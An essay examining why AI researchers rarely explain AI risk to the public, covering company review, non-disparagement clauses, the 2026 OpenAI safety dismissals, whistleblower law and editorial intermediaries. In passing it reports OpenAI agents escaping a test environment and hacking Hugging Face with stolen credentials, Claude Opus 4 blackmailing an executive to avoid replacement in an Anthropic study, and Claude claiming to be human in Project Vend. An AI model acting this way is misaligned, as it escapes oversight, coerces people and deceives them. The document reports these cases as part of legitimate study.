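The inequality from earlier shows how strong this effect can be. An author has to spend the hours, which cost wh, before knowing whether the company will approve the article. The gains, G + aB, and the expected losses, L, come only if it does. If q is the chance of approval, the author starts writing only if

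q(G + aB − L) > wh

Suppose the worried researcher from the earlier example now works at an AI company and has an idea for an article that would be worth £30,000 after subtracting L. Writing it would take 60 hours at £400 an hour, or £24,000. The researcher would write it if there were no review, but with review would start only if the chance of approval were above 80%.

The researcher could ask for approval of an outline instead. If that took 5 hours, a refusal would waste only £2,000, and it would be worth trying with any chance of approval above 25%. But reviewers may be unwilling to commit before they see the wording.

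If staff have learned which subjects to avoid, a company could truthfully report that it turned down hardly any drafts. Some company researchers may also stay quiet because they see little to warn about. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A confidentiality clause forbids staff to reveal certain information, such as how the company trains a model. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and is based entirely on public facts. An expert can write a good introduction to AI risk without revealing confidential information, but a non-disparagement clause is more of a problem because the article might have to explain what the company does badly.

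In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Within days Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

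Former staff of both companies can therefore criticise them more freely. Confidentiality clauses still apply, however, and normally outlast the job. Current staff have reason to be careful even without a non-disparagement clause, because their employer can dismiss them.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The company and the three researchers disagree about the reason.

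The dispute followed a hack that OpenAI revealed in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Many of OpenAI's AI agents had got out of a test environment and, with stolen login details, hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

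OpenAI said the three employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. The company told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was at least part of it (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

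OpenAI fired three safety researchers but has not published the details. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, that were set to delete themselves (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that model designs had leaked. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about leaks.

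The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni recalled being told in the exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He considered the official reason a pretext. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department had not done so.

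They made their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing during it, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they were at the time. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could lead to sudden dismissal the next, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". The three feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

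Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect, and employers often keep quiet about why they dismissed someone. But nobody can answer a vague accusation. If the messages have been deleted automatically, both sides will also struggle to prove what they contained. The two sides disagree less about policy than it seems, since OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to keep working with outside auditors. Constantin reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives have asked the company what the three shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal.

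The case concerned contact with an outside evaluator and access to an email account. None of the three lost a job for writing a public article, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would punish someone who did. There is even some evidence that staff could speak publicly. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing down the most advanced AI, and neither side has given it as a reason for the dismissals. But a company can hardly dismiss 394 people at once, and someone who writes an article usually does so alone.

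The case can illustrate how unclear rules make speaking publicly seem riskier. Suppose a company researcher thinks that an article carries a 1% chance of dismissal, and that losing the job would cost them £300,000. The article then adds £3,000 to their expected losses, several times a typical fee for an article. The researcher would weigh this loss even if the company would never have objected, because their decision depends on what they believe. A cautious researcher who reads that Korbak lost his job over conversations he thought were part of it may well decide that an optional article is not worth the risk. Nobody has measured how many have reasoned this way.

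### Resigning in order to speak

Some experts have left their companies so that they could talk about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Resigning was probably easier for him than for most researchers, because he was 75, famous and unlikely to need another employer.

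Coxon was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes the start of Coxon's seven-paragraph post, which accuses both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Under the exit terms that *Vox* had exposed two years earlier, a former OpenAI employee could have lost shares for writing that.

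Coxon could condemn his employers after leaving, yet his post gave no concrete examples. Perhaps he had none, or thought a short, general post would reach more people. But a former employee who reveals details of unreleased models also risks a lawsuit, and readers would need those details to check the warning. It is therefore much easier for someone who resigns to express an alarming opinion than to explain the evidence for it.

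Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, replying to Coxon, also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet. So a researcher could say such things without resigning. But a senior researcher whom the company especially wants to keep can take more risks than a new recruit.

Resigning is expensive, as Coxon's lost shares show, and a researcher can resign from a company only once. Former employees also stop seeing new internal results, and the field moves so fast that what they know may be out of date within a year. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who think their organisation is doing serious harm often stay because they believe it would behave even worse without them. Many safety researchers at AI companies stay for this reason, and they then have to follow the company's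 rules.

### What companies explain themselves

Companies also publish a good deal for general readers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and at one point claimed to be a person in a blazer. The story is easy to follow and teaches readers how AI agents fail. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published the same month, describes invented scenarios in which models from several companies faced replacement. In one, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs.

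Chief executives also write long essays. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the benefits AI could bring in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In the earlier essay, he admitted that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

An expert who writes for a company blog avoids many of the difficulties described so far. The company pays for the time and often supplies an editor and a designer. Colleagues can hardly complain, and the reviewers want the article published. An employer can therefore make some subjects much easier for its researchers to explain than others.

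This matters even if every article is accurate. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for talk of its downsides. Suppose that a company has ten encouraging results and ten worrying ones, and that its reviewers approve nine of the first and three of the second. Three quarters of what the public reads is then encouraging, although the research was evenly balanced and nobody wrote anything false. (The numbers are invented.)

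The blackmail study shows that companies publish alarming results about their own products. They may still have commercial motives, because a company can gain from looking honest or from making its models seem powerful. Readers can't tell from a single article which motive was stronger. They would learn more from knowing what the company decided not to publish.

This problem is most acute for incident reports, because often only the company has the records. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face hack and that its new monitoring tools had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. But in the letter Constantin describes, the members of Congress wrote that, months before the hack, two employees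 had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The lawmakers, who cited the *New York Times*, complained that the company had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps. METR and Redwood Research examined internal records of the hack and published a detailed report in August. They called their investigation "brief" and could see only what OpenAI let them see.

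### Universities, non-profits and governments

University researchers have the most freedom to write. In the United States, most universities accept the 1940 statement on academic freedom by the American Association of University Professors and a group of colleges. Under the statement, professors who speak as citizens should be free from institutional censorship, though they should be accurate and make clear they don't speak for the university. Professors don't need a communications department's approval to publish an article. Since most of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked outside companies, company review can't be the main reason AI researchers in general write so little for the public.

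Many professors also depend on companies for funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed what anyone wrote, but a professor who hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid criticizing the company that awards it.

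Academics also know less about the newest models. Transformer reports that training one requires more than 100,000 specialised chips, and David Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best systems. Some company staff told the magazine that they had hardly more access than academics. As a result, the experts who are freest to explain what happens inside AI companies often have to rely on what the companies publish. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that the public could hear less from AI researchers as companies with an interest in secrecy dominate the field.

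Researchers at non-profits depend on a few donors, though they have no product to protect. American government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer. Many of the private donors are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Coefficient Giving and other funders connected to the movement also pay for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Funders, grantees and company staff in the San Francisco area are often friends, housemates or partners.

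An expert who wants to tell the public that AI will kill everyone, or that this is nonsense, might worry about annoying the only people likely to fund their next project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the field's enthusiasm for one method of looking inside models "misguided", and blamed it partly on grantmakers. His openness suggests that the head of an established organisation can criticise funders. Transformer, which relies on the same funders, does not report any case of a donor punishing someone for a popular article. But a donor who loses interest in a researcher doesn't renew the grant, and the researcher may never learn why.

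Non-profits that test companies' models also need the companies' permission to access them. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication, which METR's earlier reports had not required. So even people who don't work for a company can need its approval to publish. METR declined to comment when NPR asked about the three dismissals.

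Government researchers may see unreleased models too, under similar promises of secrecy. In Britain, civil servants need permission to publish anything that draws on official information or experience, and they must stay politically impartial. A researcher at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, can help write its public reports but would find it much harder to publish an article explaining why ministers are ignoring the danger.

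### What the law protects

Most American employees of private companies work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment does not protect them from being fired for what they say, because it limits only the government. Other laws protect some kinds of speech, but most of them cover reports to authorities, not articles for the public.

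| Law | Whom it protects | Reports to authorities | Speech to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment (US) | Government staff, including those at state universities | Often | Often, if they speak as citizens and not as part of their job |
| National Labor Relations Act (US) | Most private employees except supervisors | About working conditions | About working conditions, if staff act together |
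| Sarbanes–Oxley Act (US) | Staff of companies with publicly traded shares | About suspected fraud | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | People who reveal a trade secret to report a crime | Yes, in confidence | No |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | About suspected lawbreaking | No |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Some safety staff at developers of the most advanced models | About catastrophic dangers | No |
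| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Workers | About listed kinds of wrongdoing | Only under strict conditions |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers | About breaches of many EU laws | If authorities fail to act, or the danger is imminent |

Whether American law protects employees who speak out can depend on whom they tell. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against the auditors because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects people who go to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and does not mention the press.

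SB 53 comes closest to the subject of AI risk. It protects staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such dangers, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify.

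Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws left a wider gap because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated.

Campaigners may have slightly better legal protection than people who only want to explain AI risk. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and its courts have interpreted this to include supporting a cause. An employee who argues in a newspaper for a new AI law might be able to rely on that rule, as long as they reveal no secrets. An employee who writes a neutral introduction to how companies test their models is neither campaigning nor reporting wrongdoing, and in most American states their employer could legally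 fire them for it.

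## Editors and magazines that publish experts

A magazine can take over much of the work that makes explanations slow and risky to write, while the expert remains the author. A magazine that does this is an intermediary, meaning a person or organisation that does part of the work of explaining an expert's knowledge to readers. It can't change what an employer or the law allows the expert to say.

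### An editor's work, from first call to publication

Monya Baker spent more than a decade on *Nature*'s comment desk, editing articles by scientists and policy specialists. In The Open Notebook's *Building Relationships While Editing Experts* (2026), Baker and several other editors describe how they work.

An editor either approaches an expert, often because of a news story or a new paper, or chooses among pitches, which are short proposals for articles. An expert whom an editor approaches doesn't have to search for a publisher. The invitation may also protect the expert's reputation, because scientists accept a colleague's fame more readily when the media contacted the colleague first.

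Next, the two settle on one question. Candice Bailey of The Conversation Africa asks authors for the single thing readers should take away. Baker asks what readers should think or do differently, and sometimes hears a long pause. Experts who work this out before they start writing waste fewer drafts. *Taking research beyond researchers* (2026), a set of training slides from The Conversation, has an exercise on this. In it, a researcher's text opens with robot apocalypses in science fiction and doesn't mention the research until the second paragraph. The research is about a robot that builds "children" and improves them from one generation to the next. The headline starts with the evolving robot and adds "and why it won't take over the world".

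The editor and author then agree on an outline. John Whitfield, an opinion editor at Research Professional News, used to explain too little at this stage and had to edit drafts heavily. He now talks to authors first and sends them a list of points to cover. Any disagreement about structure comes up before the author has spent twenty hours on a draft.

Baker reads a draft at least twice, looking for unstated assumptions before considering style, then cuts and reorders it. Michael Lemonick, formerly of Scientific American, once received a draft that began with a technical definition of a neurological condition. Lemonick guessed that the author had the condition and suggested starting with that experience. An introduction to AI testing could open with one test in which a model cheated, and define terms later. When a draft needs almost complete rewriting, an editor can record a conversation with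 the author and use it to fill the gaps, since many people explain things better aloud than on paper. This editing reduces the time spent on drafts, the largest part of the solo writer's 60 hours.

Experts find it hard to remove jargon because of the curse of knowledge. An editor from outside the field can point to the sentence where they got lost, and has less reason than a friend to be polite. One of Baker's authors, writing about economic statistics, twice insisted that *Nature*'s readers would know the technical terms. Baker replied that plenty of them would read GDP as guanosine diphosphate, a molecule in cells, and the author laughed and began accepting the edits. Amanda Mascarelli of The Conversation's US edition writes "Do you mean …?" and a simpler version next to a difficult sentence, so the author only has to accept or correct it.

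Baker checks facts by sending the author a numbered list of questions and asking for sources. Answering takes time, and some authors feel the editor is challenging their authority. But this step lowers the expected losses, L, because it can catch mistakes that colleagues would otherwise find in print.

Finally, the author approves the edited text. Nicola Jones, a freelance editor, asks authors to change whatever they see fit and object to inaccuracies. Experts who only give interviews seldom get that chance. Approving the text lowers the risk that an article will misquote experts or make them sound more alarmed than they are.

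The magazine then distributes the article to readers the expert would otherwise have had to attract alone. This requires little of the author and raises the public benefit, B, and often the private gain, G.

### The invented example with an editor

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example writes the same 4,000-word introduction to AI testing, but with an editor's help. The hours might change like this:

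| Invented hours for the expert | Alone | With an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reader | 2 | 1 |
| Finding out what the reader lacks | 8 | 2 |
| Examples | 10 | 6 |
| Drafts | 20 | 11 |
| Tests on readers | 8 | 0 |
| Corrections | 12 | 5 |
| Answering queries and approving edits | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |

One job listing suggests that 30 hours is plausible. *Freelance writer*, for the AI education group CivAI, allows 6 to 10 hours for an article that is usually under 1,000 words, with staff briefing the writer on the main ideas. At that pace, an article four times as long would take 24 to 40 hours.

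The worried researcher, whose time is worth £400 an hour, now has costs of £12,500 instead of £24,500. The gains are still £20,800, so this researcher writes, and would have done so even if the editor had saved only ten hours.

Halving the hours cuts the university researcher's costs from £3,500 to £2,000, which is still more than the £1,800 of gains, so the editor has to change something else as well. If fact-checking and final approval cut the expected losses from £500 to £350, the costs fall to £1,850, only £50 more than the gains. A fee of £150 would then raise the gains to £1,950, which is more than the costs.

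The magazine has to pay the editor. The Center for AI Safety has advertised for a newsletter editor at $80,000 to $110,000 a year. At $95,000 for 1,800 hours a year, 25 hours of editing would cost about $1,300, or roughly £1,000, before overheads. That is much less than the £12,000 saved if the editing frees 30 hours of the worried researcher's time. The saving for the university researcher is only £1,500, but the editing also produces an article that nobody would otherwise have written, worth £20,000 to readers. Most of those readers don't pay, so the magazine needs money from someone else.

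The example also assumes that the magazine accepts the article. If the university researcher had to finish it before finding out, they would risk £1,500 of work for a return of £1,600, which would be worthwhile only with at least a 94% chance of acceptance. A two-hour pitch would risk just £100 of work. If the magazine said yes, the remaining 28 hours would cost £1,400, which is £200 less than the return, so pitching would be worthwhile if the chance of acceptance were above 50%. Magazines that decide on pitches can therefore attract experts who would never send in a finished draft.

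### The Conversation

The Conversation, a non-profit news site founded in Australia in 2011, pairs academic authors with journalists who edit their work. It has ten editions, and more than 500 universities and other partners fund it. An editor approaches an academic, or the academic pitches an idea, and they agree on a brief. A normal article is 800 words long and appears within a few days to a week. Other media may republish it for free.

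The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) require the lead author to approve the article before publication, including the headline, pictures and captions. According to Lund University's staff guide, *The Conversation*, authors receive no payment, and outlets that republish an article must run it in full and unedited. Authors also get readership statistics, which they can use in grant applications.

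The Conversation's UK edition reported 118 million page views in 2024, with around 80% of its readers outside the UK and Ireland. The Conversation also reports that, after publishing, 63% of authors heard from the media, 36% used their article for teaching, 14% heard from policymakers or were asked by them for briefings, and 18% said citations of their research increased. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because some of those citations would have come anyway and the slides don't give the number of authors asked or compare them with similar academics who wrote nothing.

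In *Making science part of 'The Conversation'*, Rademan, Joubert and Guenther counted 3,560 authors in the first five years of The Conversation's African edition. They found that 68% had written just one article and only 66 had written more than ten. In 2022 they interviewed 21 authors, 11 who had written often and 10 who had written one to four articles.

Journalists had asked almost all the frequent authors for interviews, and half of the occasional authors said their articles had led to research collaborations. One frequent author estimated that their articles had been read more than 600,000 times. Yet most of the frequent authors and half of the others said they wrote out of duty and did not expect career benefits. These people have a fairly high *a* in the inequality, and an editor helps them act on it.

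Most authors also reported praise from colleagues. But one occasional author deliberately wrote less to be taken seriously, so even praise from colleagues doesn't remove the fear of the Sagan effect.

About half of the interviewees found the editing hard because it took a long time and sometimes changed their meaning. Half had had an idea rejected, and three had withdrawn articles because the editors had changed the text too much or because they had no time to finish. Interviewees particularly valued being able to propose articles themselves and approve the final version. The interviews covered only people who had published at least once, so they leave out academics whose pitches all failed.

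The Conversation's biggest limitation for AI risk is its rule about who may write. Authors must work for, or have a formal connection to, a university or an accredited research body, and should normally be at least doctoral students. They may write only about subjects in which they have research expertise. Snoswell and the other academics who answered there whether AI poses an existential risk met these requirements. A researcher at OpenAI or someone living on a grant generally wouldn't, however well they understand the newest models.

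### AI Frontiers and Transformer

The Center for AI Safety started AI Frontiers on 7 April 2025 to publish a wider range of experts. At the launch, AI Frontiers (2025) said that many experts who want to join the public debate on AI have to cope with noisy social media or spend years building a following. It promised to give them a more direct route and to publish new articles every week.

Authors don't need a university post. Katzke's introduction to the first articles in the Center's newsletter lists a law professor, a professional forecaster and Andy Zou, a co-founder of the AI security company Grey Swan. Zou wrote with a staff writer, Jason Hausenloy, about whether developers can stop people from manipulating AI models. Co-writing can save an expert more time than editing does, because someone else can write much of the first draft.

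AI Frontiers' *Publish an Article* suggests two ways to write accessibly. One is to explain the idea in person to someone from another field and remember how the explanation went. The other is to prepare a ten-minute slideshow, practise presenting it and write from that. Both let experts use speech to avoid their usual writing habits. The invitation doesn't mention a fee.

AI Frontiers' editors choose submissions for important ideas and accessible writing, according to its *About* page. In *Senior Editor*, a job advertisement from before the publication launched, the Center for AI Safety sought an editor to screen pitches, suggest changes to structure and argument, check claims with contributors, and preserve each author's voice.

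If AI Frontiers kept up its weekly pace, it had published about 85 articles by mid-November 2026. Readers can get them as a newsletter or podcast, with no paywall or advertising. The Conversation Africa, which covers every subject, published about 20 articles a week in its first five years.

Transformer, which started as a mostly one-person newsletter and now has a team of reporters and editors, pays experts $200 for an opinion piece, ideally of 800 words, and more for reported features, depending on the work involved. Someone who spends ten hours on an opinion piece earns $20 an hour, far less than most AI researchers could earn elsewhere. The fee can persuade an expert who is undecided about writing, as in the example, but it is too small to compensate most experts for their time.

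An expert pitching an opinion piece to Transformer has to offer a clear argument instead of a topic, and ideally suggest what readers should do. AI Frontiers also publishes mostly arguments. Of the 13 articles at the top of its list on 19 November 2026, only Jeff Sebo's guide to AI welfare had a title suggesting an explanation. The newest, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), called on humanists to take over the lead from effective altruists. An argument can include a lot of explanation, but someone who only wants to describe how testers examine a model may struggle to get a pitch accepted.

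Both publications also write largely for people who already follow AI. Transformer says that many of its readers work in AI policy and industry, and AI Frontiers wants to reach technical experts, academic researchers and policymakers. These readers still need some things explained, because a biologist and an AI researcher may not know each other's fields. But a good article for officials can assume too much knowledge for someone who has just left school. Of the three, only The Conversation consistently writes for readers with no background.

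### Smaller magazines and blogging fellowships

*AI Matters*, the quarterly newsletter of ACM SIGAI, a computing society's AI group, has unusually low entry requirements. The group accepts a quick idea, a short pitch or a full draft, and offers to help shape it. This makes the newsletter a good place to practise, but most of its readers are in the field, and an article about a new model may be several months old when it appears.

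The Roots of Progress Institute, an American non-profit that promotes technological progress, commissions essays of about 2,500 words on AI's near future, starting from a pitch of a few paragraphs. Its editors said they saw room for at least a couple of dozen articles, but they soon had many more pitches than they could handle. When a reader asked if the pitch form was still open, the institute replied that there was already "a very long backlog".

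Blogging fellowships train writers rather than edit individual articles. Roots of Progress began one in 2023 that combined a writing course with feedback on drafts. In 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* set up a fellowship in which established bloggers advised people who wanted to blog about AI. That November, the organisation behind LessWrong ran Inkhaven, a month-long residency in Berkeley where writers on any subject had to publish a post every day or leave.

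A fellowship can make every later article less work, because participants learn to choose a question and cut a draft without help. They also get their own audience and don't need a magazine's approval. But a full working month on a fellowship is about 150 hours, which would cost the worried researcher £60,000 in lost research. A fellowship makes sense for someone who plans to write regularly, but an expert with one introduction to write would do better to find an editor.

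### Delays, mistakes and headlines

A magazine that turns an article around in a week suits most experts, but a backlog can cancel that advantage. An author who waits two months for a reply may have to replace the models and results in an article about AI, which uses up some of the time the editor was supposed to save. Transformer tells people to follow up if they hear nothing in a couple of days, and to assume a refusal if it still doesn't answer. This is blunt, but it lets authors quickly take the idea elsewhere. The Conversation also helps by telling academics what makes a good pitch, so they can drop weak ideas themselves.

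Because editors outside the field don't know the subject, they make good test readers but may be poor judges of a technical claim. An editor can ask for a source and confirm that it contains a number, but it is much harder to tell whether the experiment behind the number shows what the author says. Some authors whom Rademan and colleagues interviewed saw the lack of peer review at The Conversation as a drawback.

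An editor can also overstate a finding while shortening it, but the author can catch that before approving the text. The editor is not well placed to catch an exaggeration by the author. The Center for AI Safety's advertisement asked for five years in journalism or editing and a strong understanding of technology, but did not require experience in AI research. AI Frontiers has an AI researcher, Dan Hendrycks, as editor-in-chief. Other magazines could send technical drafts to a second expert, preferably one who disagrees with the author. Even a two-hour review would catch some errors, though finding a willing reviewer might delay the article by a week.

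Headlines matter to an expert who fears looking alarmist, because many colleagues will read only the headline. The Conversation lets its authors reject a headline. At many newspapers, editors write headlines without asking the author, and Transformer's pitching guide includes no commitment either way. A cautious expert can ask who approves the headline before agreeing to write. Editors need some say, since a headline that includes every caveat will attract few readers, but they lose little by showing it to the author first.

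### Who pays for the magazines

AI Frontiers depends on the Center for AI Safety, which also campaigns about AI's dangers. Hendrycks runs both and contributes essays, including one arguing that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. AI Frontiers' About page discloses the Center's support but doesn't describe any rule separating the editors' decisions from the Center's campaigns.

The articles are more varied than this might suggest. In one of the first, Kevin Frazier argued for creating opportunities with AI as well as guarding against its risks, and a later one was against nationalising AI. Williams criticised effective altruism, although the Center has had money from Coefficient Giving, which is close to that movement. But Hendrycks has criticised the movement too, so publishing Williams does not show how the magazine treats writers who disagree with its editor. Regular articles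 by experts who think existential risk is a distraction would be a better sign.

Transformer has more detailed safeguards. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, and its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders don't choose or review stories, and articles about a funder disclose the relationship. The magazine doesn't sell advertising or space for opinion pieces, and it bars staff from owning shares in individual companies it covers. Reporters must disclose romantic and financial relationships but not friendships. This is a larger gap in AI safety than in most fields, because funders, researchers and company staff are often friends or housemates.

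Wang (2026) makes a much broader accusation about this funding network. *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student-run *Stanford Review*, alleges that effective altruists coordinated a campaign to win public support for slowing AI. It traces links between campaigners through past jobs, donations and accounts on an online forum, and includes a research institute funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. The links show that many of these people know each other and share donors, but not that a donor altered anyone's article, and Wang doesn't examine Transformer's journalism. One link is a campaigner's former job at Roots of Progress, which has had a grant from OpenAI for its AI essays, so the same institute could be used to allege coordination on either side.

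A month earlier, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) had argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting similar accusations for their own reasons. It also accepted that well-funded groups on the safety side deserve scepticism, like any powerful interest group.

A more serious objection is that donors can influence which magazines exist by funding editors whose views they like, without ever touching an article. Transformer's stated premise is that AI might soon reshape society and could pose large risks. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund among Tarbell's other funders, and both share much of that concern. An editor who considered the concern silly would have to look elsewhere for money, and rules about reviewing stories would not change that.

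Industry funding raises the same problem. A reader of Roots of Progress pointed out that OpenAI was paying for essays that assumed slower progress than the company might expect, and wondered if OpenAI hoped to avoid regulation. The reader added that funding only people who agree with the funder would also be bad.

Hundreds of universities fund The Conversation, so no single one has much power over it. But they share an interest in making academics look useful, which made established media wary at first. The site's free articles also compete with the work of paid science journalists.

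A magazine's funding affects its authors as well as its readers, because colleagues may see an article in AI Frontiers or Transformer as a sign that its author has taken a side. Sceptics might therefore refuse to write for either magazine, which would leave it more one-sided than its editors intended. University researchers can avoid the problem by writing for The Conversation, but it is usually closed to researchers at AI companies, whose motives readers already have more reason to question.

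## Journalists, video makers and others who explain experts' work

An expert who has no time to write an article, even with a good editor, may still have time to answer questions and check someone else's draft. This only helps if that person understands the research well enough to explain it, and such people are hard to find.

### Wentworth's search for distillers

In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that many technical researchers in the field were "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their work so that other people could follow it. He gave an example from his own research on abstraction, the way a few facts can sum up a complicated thing. He had worked out the rough mathematics of a new result, but he published it about two months later because it was so much work to explain. Even then he didn't think much of the explanation, and he still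 hadn't written one that showed why the result was interesting.

Olah and Carter had said that distillation, the work of rewriting research, lacked a career path. Wentworth wanted more people to specialise in it, and he described two kinds of job. An independent distiller picks published research, explains it with new examples and says why it matters. His example was Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, though Miles aims at a broader audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu had done for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

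The skills he asked for are demanding. Distillers have to invent examples while they read a mathematical argument, find the simple story behind it, and write or draw well, and they have to do most of the work of bridging the gap between researcher and reader. Adjuncts also need to write quickly, without much perfectionism. Someone who can do all this could often do research instead, so, like the researchers, they give up research time to explain ideas to others. Wentworth believed Xu had always meant to move on to research.

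One commenter doubted that explaining should be a separate job. Researchers, like explainers, spend much of their time working through their own confusion, and trying to explain a result may reveal that it is wrong. The commenter had spent much of the previous five months on an explanatory project, and suspected that writing it had taught them more than reading it would teach anyone else. If so, researchers who hand over all their explaining miss some of what they would have learned, though an adjunct who keeps asking why one step follows from another might help them learn some of it anyway.

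Another commenter thought "dilution" would be a better word. Researchers can often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers need many more steps to understand it. School-leavers certainly do, since they need most of the background that Wentworth's distillers could assume their readers already had.

The post was popular, and in the following months organisers set up distillation contests and added distillation to a training programme for new researchers. A later reviewer of the post thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. People often wrote distillations to teach themselves a subject, which was reasonable for them but filled the forums with beginners' explanations. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, which a contest doesn't automatically produce. A contest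 pays once for a finished piece, so even the winner has little reason to spend the next two years getting better at explaining.

### Volunteers and paid writers at AISafety.info

Robert Miles also started AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about existential risk from AI. Anyone can draft an answer. Other contributors comment on it, and a reviewer checks it before it goes on the site.

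In February 2023 AI Safety Info advertised its first paid fellowship, offering up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. Applicants first had to write and edit for the site as volunteers, and the organisers chose people who wrote consistently good answers and gave useful feedback to others. For the second fellowship they held a three-day writing event that June, with prizes of up to $1,000. AI Safety Info's *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* says the organisers would choose fellows mainly for good entries and help for other writers. The event also had somewhere to put the articles, which one of the organisers thought some earlier contests had lacked.

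By October 2023, after both fellowships, AI Safety Info had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. Five writers on those terms cost $37,500 per fellowship, so the two fellowships would have cost $75,000, or about $270 per published answer. This estimate is rough because volunteers wrote some of the answers, and it leaves out the drafts and the time of organisers and programmers.

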